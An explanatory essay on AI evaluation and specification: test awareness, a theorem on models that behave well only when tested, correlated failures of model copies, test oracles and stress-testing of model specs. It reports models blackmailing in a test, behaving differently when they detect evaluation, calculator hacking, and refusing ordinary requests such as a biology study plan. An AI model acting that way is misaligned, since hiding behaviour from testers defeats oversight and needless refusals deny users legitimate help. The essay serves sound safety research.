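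Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 a similar question about its own runs. They also checked how often it had reasoned about the people or systems overseeing it.

| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
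| SWE-bench, a programming test | 100% | 29.06% |

The model could easily spot the tests, largely because of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues, which is a strong argument for the method.

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently during one. To find out whether it does, researchers need an experiment like Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to 7% after they suppressed its recognition of the test. By the rule above, the original 180 runs without blackmail give an upper bound of 1.7%, but that bound doesn't apply to a model that believes the situation is real.

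### Two models with the same test results

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that even a long series of tests might not expose a model that behaves well only when tested. Its theorem assumes that testers observe a limited set of situations, that a model can respond to clues that it is in one of them, and that two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Testers then cannot use the results to tell the two models apart.

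The probability of any test record depends on what the testers do and how the model responds. Both are the same for the two models, so each possible record is as likely with one model as with the other. Repeating the same tests doesn't help distinguish them, because it only measures their shared behaviour more precisely.

The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro says he doesn't intend the theorem as a universal impossibility result. He illustrates it with a simulated agent that has to cross lava by a bridge. In testing, the bridge always had guardrails. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another took risky shortcuts whenever it saw no guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time, respectively. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

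A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the difference at once. The theorem is a problem for testers who don't know which clue a model is using or can't remove it.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one response when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. It did so perfectly, but gave the intended response only 15.9% of the time when he reworded the instructions. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to behave this way, but it is little evidence that ordinary training would produce such a model.

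A second result in the paper is more encouraging for testers. It limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use:

difference ≤ √(2I)

Here *I* measures how much information the model's surroundings give about whether it is in a test. If they give none, *I* is zero and the model has to behave the same way in tests as in real use. Making tests more realistic therefore limits how much its behaviour can differ between the two.

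Tests for rare failures, though, would need to be extremely realistic. If I is 0.005, the failure rates could differ by as much as 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points, I would have to be below 0.0000005. GPT-5.2 classified real and replayed conversations as tests at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the replayed ones contained few clues. But GPT-5.2 may have missed some clues, so this doesn't establish that I is anywhere near that small. Evidence from a model's activations could help, since it doesn't rely on behaviour alone.

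### One audit for every copy

Copies of a model have exactly the same weights, so a developer who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them and can give them all the same fix. A car manufacturer that tests some of its cars has to allow for differences between those cars and the rest.

This works only if the copies are the same and people use them in similar ways. A company might audit a model and then serve customers a version that rounds its numbers more coarsely to save money. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares outputs to detect such substitutions. Different instructions or tools can also make identical models behave differently, so an audit of a chatbot may not apply to a coding agent built on the same weights.

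The same property makes copies tend to fail together. If an airline has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading a new fare rule, about 10 of them will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. If the airline uses 1,000 copies of a model instead, the extreme case is a 1% chance that all of them misread the rule and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of mistakes is still 10, but the airline now runs a small risk of getting every booking wrong at once.

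Real copies fall somewhere between these cases. They see different conversations and make different random choices, so they don't all fail at the same moment. But if the weights make a certain mistake likely, every copy is likely to make it. Calculator hacking, estimated at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, is a tendency of GPT-5.4 as a whole, so OpenAI couldn't eliminate it by taking a few defective copies out of service. Similarly, someone who finds a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards can often use it on the others.

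Correlated failures also make copies poor at checking each other's work. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, only 1 in 1,000 faults will get past all three. Three copies of one model might all miss the same 10%, so the second and third would add nothing. Running more copies helps much more with mistakes a model makes by chance than with mistakes it makes consistently.

### Deciding which runs count as failures

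Counting failures requires a rule for what counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues gave a grading model the same written instructions before and after each release. This made the comparison fair, but if the instructions leave out some kind of misconduct, the forecast and the later measurement will both miss it and may still agree perfectly. An automated search for new problems can help, and the researchers found that theirs would have flagged calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But someone still had to decide that it was misbehaviour rather than a harmless way to do a sum.

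The six categories for the model's response in the blackmail experiment included whistleblowing as well as explicit blackmail. In an invented example, 3,000 runs contain no blackmail or threats, but the model reports the executive in 60 of them. The developer can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 if only blackmail and threats count as failures, but the same runs give an estimate of 1 in 50 if whistleblowing counts too. Another million runs would make either figure more precise, but the developer would still have to decide whether to count whistleblowing as a failure.

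## Why full access to a system does not say what it should do

The developer would still face that decision if she knew everything about the model. Suppose she could explain every weight, replay any run perfectly and predict what the model would do in any situation. No current tool comes close, but the assumption removes every practical limit on access, so any difficulty that remains must have another cause. The central argument of this subject runs as follows:

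1. Whether a system meets an exact specification depends only on the specification, the system and the conditions in which it runs. Someone who knew all three completely could, in principle, always tell.
2. Any number of different specifications are compatible with the same facts about the system. It meets some of them and violates others, and nothing in those facts marks one specification as what the people responsible want.
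3. To find out which specification expresses the target, someone needs evidence about those people. Where they are undecided or want incompatible things, someone also has to make a normative choice, which is a choice about what ought to happen.
4. Full access can therefore settle verification, but it can't settle validation.

The first premise covers only exact specifications. Choosing one exact version of "treat customers fairly" falls under the third premise. A written specification may also contradict itself, and then no system can meet it. The first premise includes the words "in principle" because the calculation might be far too long to carry out, as the results on mathematical proof suggest.

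### A refund agent under two rules

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's AI agent handles 1,000 refund requests. The written policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the agent grants all 700 requests that arrive in time. Of the 300 late requests, 65 come from customers in hardship, such as people who have just lost their jobs. The agent grants 40 of these and refuses the other 25. It also refuses the remaining 235 late requests.

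Under a strict rule, no late request should succeed. Under a hardship rule, late requests should succeed if the customer is in hardship.

| Requests | Number | Agent's decision | Strict rule | Hardship rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 700 | Granted | Correct | Correct |
| Late, no hardship | 235 | Refused | Correct | Correct |
| Late, hardship | 40 | Granted | Violation | Correct |
| Late, hardship | 25 | Refused | Correct | Violation |

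The agent's error rate is 4% under the strict rule and 2.5% under the hardship rule, and no case is an error under both.

With full access, the retailer's engineers find a direction in the activations that tracks financial distress. Replays show that the agent grants a late refund when the customer mentions hardship in the first message, and refuses when the customer mentions it later. When the engineers move the mention of hardship to the first message in the 25 refused requests, the agent grants them all, so the engineers have now explained all 65 decisions.

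A manager who wants the strict rule could use this finding to make the agent ignore hardship, while one who wants the hardship rule could use it to make the agent notice hardship wherever it comes up. The finding gives neither manager a reason to change their mind. The agent's 40 refunds out of 65 requests show only what its training produced, so they aren't evidence that the hardship rule is right. If the engineers retrained the agent to refuse all 65, the retailer would still want the same thing as before.

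Asking whoever wrote the policy whether they had thought about hardship would help much more. The retailer could also look at complaints, the law and the cost. At £50 a refund, the hardship rule would cost £3,250 for every 1,000 requests. The retailer might then learn that its customers want leniency and its owners don't. It may by then have all the evidence it could use, but somebody still has to decide whether to be lenient.

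A system's records may contain some evidence of what people want. For example, a transcript could include an email in which a manager explains what a policy is for. Reading the email would help with validation, but only because the manager wrote down what she wanted.

### Why nobody can verify the specification itself

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar point about mathematical proof. A proof that an agent is safe has the form

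if the environment satisfies φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies ψ

Here φ stands for the assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. An agent with such a proof can still behave badly if φ is false or ψ leaves out something people care about.

In their example of a bad requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A robot that does this ten times with 100 grams of dirt has cleaned up a kilogram, and a verifier would correctly confirm that it meets its requirement. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

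Russell and colleagues conclude that "it is not possible to verify the specification". Proving that the specification ψ leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", which doesn't exist. A researcher could write one and prove that ψ satisfies it, but the new definition would need the same check. Eventually a person has to read a statement and judge whether it describes what they want.

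The extra proof is still useful. People can judge "the floor is clean" more easily than 50 pages of requirements for a cleaning robot, so a proof that meeting those requirements guarantees a clean floor would make their judgement more reliable.

### The test-oracle problem

Software testers face the same difficulty in practice. They call a procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly in a test a *test oracle*. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is easy to write, because the output should equal the input multiplied by itself. For most programs it is much harder. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of those advances addressed how to check the results. They define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but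 add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

Testers can get an oracle with little effort by deriving it from the program itself. A tool called Daikon runs a program on many inputs and lists the patterns that held every time, such as "the balance is never negative". Testers can then treat the patterns as rules. But a pattern may be an accident or a bug, so people have to filter the list, and they aren't very good at it. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect patterns that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. A similar tool might infer that the refund agent should grant late requests that open with a hardship story, and by that rule the agent would have made no errors.

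Another readily available oracle is an earlier version of the program. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, warn that tests built this way have to pass on the current version, so they can't catch bugs it already has. In one of their examples, a program should give each new product an empty list of suppliers, but a bug gives it no list at all. A carelessly written test accepts both, because the programming language treats them alike in that check, and it keeps accepting the bug in later versions. To address this, Meta, where Harman and O'Hearn work, asks an engineer to confirm that each generated test should pass.

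This assumes that the engineer knows the right answer. Harman and colleagues reject the idea that software always has a single correct oracle, since one user's oracle may contradict another's. For practical purposes, they let whoever wrote a code change decide. That is sensible, but it settles whose judgement counts by convention. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) reports an argument that the only possible oracle for a learning system is its end user, which would be a different convention.

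In a survey reported in *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), 25 of 26 practitioners said the hardest part of testing was determining what to test, and one said it was writing the test scripts. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in deciding what a system should do. However, "what to test" covers more than deciding which outputs are correct, and 26 people are too few to support firm conclusions about the profession.

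### What people's behaviour leaves open

The third premise requires evidence about people, and the obvious source is their behaviour. Suppose human staff handled the retailer's refunds for ten years and granted about six in ten late requests from customers in hardship. The company may have had a hardship rule that busy staff sometimes forgot, or a strict rule that kind staff sometimes broke.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle questions like this. They describe a person as a combination of two things. The *reward function* R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's *policy* π, a full description of what the person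 does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, so that watching the person any longer would teach her nothing. Every possible reward function still fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into π. Three extreme explanations always work:

- The person values nothing, and acts entirely out of habit.
- The person values exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
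- The person hates exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Nobody would believe the third explanation of the refund clerk's behaviour. We usually reject far-fetched explanations using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest one that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't rule this one out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can be used to calculate the person's policy, the rule for what they do in each situation, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each extreme explanation adds only a few lines to the policy, so all of them are about as simple as an explanation can get. And for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and acts as if pursuing the reverse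 of what they want.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. The paper mentions an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to separate their taste for chocolate from the effect of an irrelevant number.

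This last step is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the objection that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

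With such assumptions, behaviour can be very informative. If the retailer assumes that its staff make most of their mistakes when rushed, it can check whether the refusals cluster on busy days. If they do, that is some evidence for the hardship rule.

The theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning more by looking inside a person or a model. But someone who looked inside would still have to decide whether to call each part a value or a bias, and an impulse to help a crying customer could be either.

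Developers can also ask people what they prefer, for example by having them choose between two answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the difficulty of inferring rewards from demonstrations as one reason to learn from feedback instead. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that any such method has to assume a model of how people's preferences lead to their choices, and that using a poor model risks learning the wrong thing. They studied whether researchers could get people to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better. If this works, people's choices become easier to interpret, but the researchers still choose the model.

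### Proofs that take the specification as an input

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) separates specifying what a system should do from checking whether it does it. The paper proposes three components for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or at least to bound the probability that it doesn't.

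The verifier needs a specification, which has to come from somewhere else. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should ideally come from collective deliberation about acceptable risks. They rank ways of producing a specification on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, a pool of human judges assesses the system's safety. At level 3, experts write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. Level 7 would be a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context, which nobody knows how to write.

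Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, so a developer might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs, which better tools for reading activations could provide. But "harm" is also vague, and better tools wouldn't resolve disagreements about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar trouble with requirements that an AI never lie, or that it always follow human instructions.

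The approach is most promising where the specification is short and uncontroversial. Proposed examples include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and the translation of a program from one language to another. In translation, the main requirement is that the new program do the same as the old one, so the old program serves as the standard for correctness, and the new one may inherit its bugs.

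Critics of the programme have mostly attacked the world model. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and nobody can describe a human body or a society precisely enough to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least

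(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a world model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, its chance of predicting a 1,000-step task without error is only 37%. Long tasks would therefore need an extremely accurate world model. But even a perfect one would not settle which borderline cases count as "harm".

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too. This is a fair defence of their programme, but it doesn't make the specification any easier to write. They also expect AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the retailer, that search would return the 65 hardship requests. A manager could answer a question about those 65 customers far more easily than a general question about what she wants from a refund policy.

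Dalrymple is affiliated on the paper with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, funded six teams to study how specifications and verification could reflect societal values. The programme has since changed direction. ARIA called off the selection for one of its technical areas and published an interview about the change (ARIA, 2025), and in May 2026 it updated its plans to concentrate on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the shift to AI's rapid progress, so this isn't evidence that specifying values proved too hard. Still, cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because few people dispute that a stranger shouldn't be able to log in to a hospital's computers.

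### Faults that need only a partial standard

Developers can look for bad behaviour before they have fully defined good behaviour, by starting with a few things that almost any specification would forbid. Software testers do this with *implicit oracles*, which rely on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. A common method, *fuzzing*, feeds a program random inputs until it crashes or does something else obviously wrong, so testers don't have to specify what the program is for.

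The method finds real problems. Barr and colleagues cite a study of web applications in which 60% showed anomalies and execution failures. But Harman and colleagues describe the bugs it can catch as a very restricted class, though a serious one. A crash also isn't always a fault. Barr and colleagues mention systems designed to find crashes, where crashing may be what the tester wants.

Lying and sabotage are the nearest equivalents for AI agents. If the refund agent tells a customer that the money is on its way but never sends it, that is wrong under the strict rule, the hardship rule and almost any other rule a retailer would adopt. Access is very useful in this case because the payment log shows that the statement was false, and the agent's activations may help show whether it was a lie or a mistake.

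The two refund rules also agree about 935 of the 1,000 requests. If the agent had refused some customers who applied on time, the retailer could have called that a fault without deciding what to do about hardship.

The retailer could even find some errors among the disputed requests. Suppose each of the 25 refused customers has a match among the 40 who got refunds, with the same product, delay and hardship, differing only in when they mentioned the hardship. In each pair, the refund was wrong under the strict rule and the refusal was wrong under the hardship rule, so the agent made at least 25 errors either way. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which testers compare a program's answers to related inputs when they don't know the right answer to either. The retailer still wouldn't know which decision in each pair to reverse.

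Even this check assumes that the retailer wants to treat similar customers alike. If the retailer had set aside money for 40 goodwill refunds, first come, first served, and the 25 customers had applied after the money ran out, every decision could have been correct.

People also disagree about borderline cases of lying and sabotage. Most people wouldn't call it a lie when an agent writes that it is "happy to help", but some would object if it invented a human name and a childhood in Leeds. In the hypothetical probe example earlier, counting flattery as deception nearly halved the hit rate. Whether deleting a database is sabotage depends on what its owner asked for. Partial standards are therefore also specifications that come from people, but people agree so widely about the clear cases that a developer rarely has to ask.

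This helps a lot with detection. Deception and sabotage are among the failures that worry safety researchers most, and a developer can search for clear cases of both with only a rough idea of what else she wants. It helps much less with describing a good agent. An agent that never crashes, never lies, treats similar customers alike and refuses every refund would pass all but one of the checks above, and it would fail that one only because both rules require refunds for customers who apply on time. The rules disagree on only 65 of the 1,000 requests, but those requests may also matter disproportionately, because they come from the customers who most need the money.

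### Reading human values out of a model

A language model has learned from a huge amount of writing about fairness, hardship and money, and it may have picked up many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. If so, its weights contain evidence about people, and a developer with access to the weights might be able to extract the evidence that the third premise requires.

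She could try this by building a probe from cases that people had judged fair or unfair, then testing it on new ones. If it matched people's judgements 95% of the time and classified the hardship refunds as fair, that would be useful evidence, and cheaper than surveying people about every new question.

But she needed people's judgements to build the probe and to test it. Without them, she couldn't tell whether a direction represented "people consider this fair", "this sounds polite" or "developers rewarded answers like this". The probe might stop matching people's judgements on unfamiliar questions, where she would most want its help. The people whose writing the model learned from may also differ from the retailer's customers.

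Developers also use later training to move a model towards their own ideas of good behaviour, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude. A developer who looks for values in such a model may partly be finding the ones she or her colleagues trained into it.

The developer could also ask the model whether customers would think the refunds fair. Much of the benefit would come from what the model has learned about people, which is available to anyone who can chat with it. With access to its activations, she could also check the answer, for example by seeing whether the model was telling her what she seemed to want to hear. That would help her decide what the system should do, but only if she knew how to read the activations.

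Where people broadly agree, a good prediction of their judgement may be all a retailer needs, but they may not agree about the hardship rule. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 80% of customers and 30% of shareholders would support it. A manager who has already decided to follow her customers can adopt the rule, but she can't work out from these percentages how much weight to give each group. The developer might find that the model represents the hardship rule as the better one, but that would be another fact about a system, and the manager would still have to decide whether she agrees.

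## Unclear objectives and what repeated runs reveal about them

The retailer's manager at least had two clear rules to choose between. Many written standards are less clear, and for some kinds of work nobody could write a full standard in advance.

### Work that nobody can specify beforehand

Byrnes makes this argument in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. At the engineering firm where Byrnes used to work, colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as output a measurement every few milliseconds with noise below a set limit.

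He then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one yet. The AI would be both valuable and hard to specify because its owners wouldn't know what it should do next.

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of documentation on specific behaviours and acceptable error rates. One objection to Byrnes is that a developer only needs to specify what the AI must not do while running a company, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a clever AI that follows only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI follows their spirit, he argues, the list might as well have one item, "Don't do bad things", since he sees no reason why 300 pages would make such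 an AI any easier to build.

Adding detail to a document doesn't make a system obey it, and offers little protection against a system that looks for loopholes. But detail does help a system that is trying to do what people want and may not know what that is. In the airline test, an agent that tried only to follow the spirit of the fare policy would have had to guess whether the airline minded customers paying for an upgrade in order to change a flight. One more sentence in the policy would have made this clear.

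Others have suggested narrower standards. Anton Troynikov, replying to Byrnes, proposed limits on measurable quantities, such as a system's computing power and electricity use. A commenter on the post suggested specifying only the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible, as engineers do to prevent industrial accidents. Limits like these are easier to write and check, but an AI could still defraud customers while staying within its electricity limit.

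### Gaps, ambiguity and contradiction

AI companies still write long documents, called *model specs*, that describe how their models should behave. Examples include Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior". Developers use these documents in training, for instance by having a model criticise and revise its own answers against the written principles, so a mistake in the document can end up in the model.

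Such a document can be unclear in three ways. Suppose a retailer's refund policy is to grant requests made within 30 days, refuse all later ones, and always refund faulty goods.

- A *gap* is a matter on which the rules give no guidance. Nothing in this policy says whether to tell refused customers about the manufacturer's warranty, so an agent that mentions it and an agent that doesn't both comply.
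- An *ambiguity* is wording that reasonable people read differently. The 30 days might start when the customer pays or when the parcel arrives.
- A *contradiction* leaves no way to comply. If a toaster turns out to be faulty and the customer complains on day 40, the agent has to break one rule or another.

Gaps, ambiguities and contradictions in an objective tend to produce different results when several models answer the same request and other models judge the answers. With a gap, the answers vary widely and all pass. With an ambiguity, the judges disagree about whether an answer passes. With a contradiction, every answer fails.

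### Asking twelve models the same hard questions

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that running models helps with specification. The researchers took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. They had three models write requests that would bring each pair into conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the two values. The final set contained over 300,000 distinct requests.

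They gave these requests to twelve models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and a model placed each response on the scale. The disagreement score uses the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the numbers are:

D = the larger of (standard deviation for value 1, standard deviation for value 2)

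For example, five models might score 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 for one value, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. D would then be 2.1. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as strong disagreement. A group can reach 1.5 only if at least two of its models are three or more points apart, such as one that strongly favours a value and one that is neutral.

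They then used the five OpenAI models to check whether strong disagreement pointed to faults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) read the whole spec and labelled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if most judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers did this for 1,000 requests from each of three groups.

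| | Random requests | All twelve models disagreed strongly | OpenAI's models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five OpenAI models passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five models failed to comply with the spec on 5.1% of the requests where their responses diverged, compared with 1.1% of random requests. If a spec is clear and consistent, at least one of five very different responses will probably comply, so when all five fail, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spec is unclear or inconsistent.

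Part of the increase may have occurred because the requests that divided the models were hard to answer well under any spec. Models failed more often on these requests in general, and among the requests where at least one model failed, the share on which all five failed rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. More varied answers to a clear spec should have lowered that share, so the result still supports Zhang and colleagues, but less strongly than a nearly fivefold increase suggests.

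The individual cases are more convincing. In one, a user wanted information that could be dangerous but might also help legitimate research. The spec has a principle to "assume best intentions" as well as safety restrictions, so a model broke part of the spec whether it helped or refused. In another, a user who feared for their safety asked how to make a weapon. All five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe while others offered nothing, but the judges passed them all. The spec has a gap there, because it gives no reason to prefer the more helpful refusal.

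Ambiguities showed up as arguments between the judges. A parent asked for a science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change. Judging one response, o3 passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less factual. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

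κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. They flagged about 40% of responses, so they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Such moderate agreement is useful evidence that the spec is ambiguous, but it also makes the failure rates less certain. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when judged by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

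Zhang and colleagues got all of this from repeated runs, without seeing anyone's weights.

### When disagreement misleads

Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the spec. Claude 4 Opus refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology, an ordinary educational request. Zhang and colleagues attribute its disagreements with Claude 4 Sonnet on such topics mainly to a separate filter for dangerous content that Anthropic ran with Opus, so reading Anthropic's constitution would not have revealed the main cause.

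Models from different companies also follow different documents, so we can learn little about either one from a disagreement between Claude and GPT. The comparison among OpenAI's own models is therefore the most informative part of the experiment. Even there, Zhang and colleagues accept in their summary that training data and other factors contribute to the differences. They also point out that the values came from Claude's conversations and that the models that did the scoring were mostly Claude models, which could have biased the results.

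Agreement between models can also hide a conflict between the spec's principles. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusals followed the spec's principles on factual accuracy but broke its principle to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". A developer who looked only at requests that divided the models would have missed this conflict.

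A search like this also covers only situations that a person can think of or a model can generate. The requests came from values that had already appeared in conversations with Claude. That's a good way to find gaps related to what people ask a chatbot today, but it can miss questions about later developments, just as a similar search in 1994 wouldn't have produced questions about cloud computing.

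### Checking the document instead of the behaviour

Judging a spec by how models behave is also difficult because OpenAI revises its Model Spec and its models on different schedules, and outsiders don't know which version of the spec it used to train a given model. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the document itself and didn't test how well any model follows it.

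Their system, VeriSpec, split the Model Spec of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules. Each rule has a condition P, which says when it applies, and a requirement Q, which says what the model must then do. The spec also ranks its rules by authority, and a higher rule overrides a lower one, so VeriSpec looked for conflicts only between rules of equal rank. Two such rules are inconsistent if

there is a situation s where P₁ and P₂ both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂

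The 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, but the two rules in most pairs are unrelated. VeriSpec sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups, and Claude Opus 5 searched each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a specific situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict. It found 13 candidates for about $56. Two reviewers then checked them by hand and confirmed five.

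One of the five concerns code. Under one rule, a model that transforms text should leave alone everything the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant to be used should typically run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in a program with a missing bracket, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The program won't run unless the model adds the bracket, but adding it changes something the user didn't ask about. The model can't explain the problem in a separate note either, because the user wanted only code.

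Rules also conflict when a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that will go straight into another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

Requiring evidence made a large difference. When Claude Opus 5 searched the same groups without having to justify each report in this way, it reported 221 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed only three. Most of the others turned out not to be conflicts once somebody read the surrounding text. When it was given the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, and the reviewers confirmed none.

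Even in the confirmed cases, whether the rules contradict each other depends on how one reads them. The word "typically" in the rule about code could allow an exception for the program with the missing bracket. In another case, a mother describes conduct that puts her child at risk and then asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mum. Under one rule the model *may* be polite to avoid making certain anxieties worse, and under the other it shouldn't flatter people. A model that declined to reassure her would break neither rule, so the case doesn't seem to meet Xie and colleagues' own definition. Some of the five cases may be ambiguities rather than contradictions. Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed, and it doesn't check for gaps in the rules.

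The experiment is still evidence that faults in a spec can be found without access to the system it governs. Claude Opus 5 did a lot of the work, but as a cheap and fairly careful reader. OpenAI could run the same check on a draft before training any model on it. Running the models remains more useful for finding gaps, since two models may handle a request in ways that nobody had thought to compare.

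### Tests that take the spec as given

Most research on model specs measures only whether models follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement in three companies' specs. They proposed the modest standard that a company's model should satisfy the company's own spec when judged by a copy of itself or another of the company's models. By this measure, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

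These scores don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers. Google's score is also hard to compare with the others, because the researchers judged its Gemini models by 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, and Google may never have trained Gemini to follow them.

Ahmed and colleagues found their most interesting result for specification by accident. One statement in OpenAI's spec requires a model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer and avoid advice that could injure someone if it were wrong. In an emergency test scenario, the selected models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them all as non-compliant. After reading the judges' explanations, Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the statement's wording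 was at fault, because the situation called for CPR instructions.

Here a compliance test exposed a bad specification, but only because the researchers already believed that helping to save a life mattered more than following the specification's exact wording. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the models were careless about emergencies, and a developer who trained on those scores would have taught its models to stop explaining CPR.

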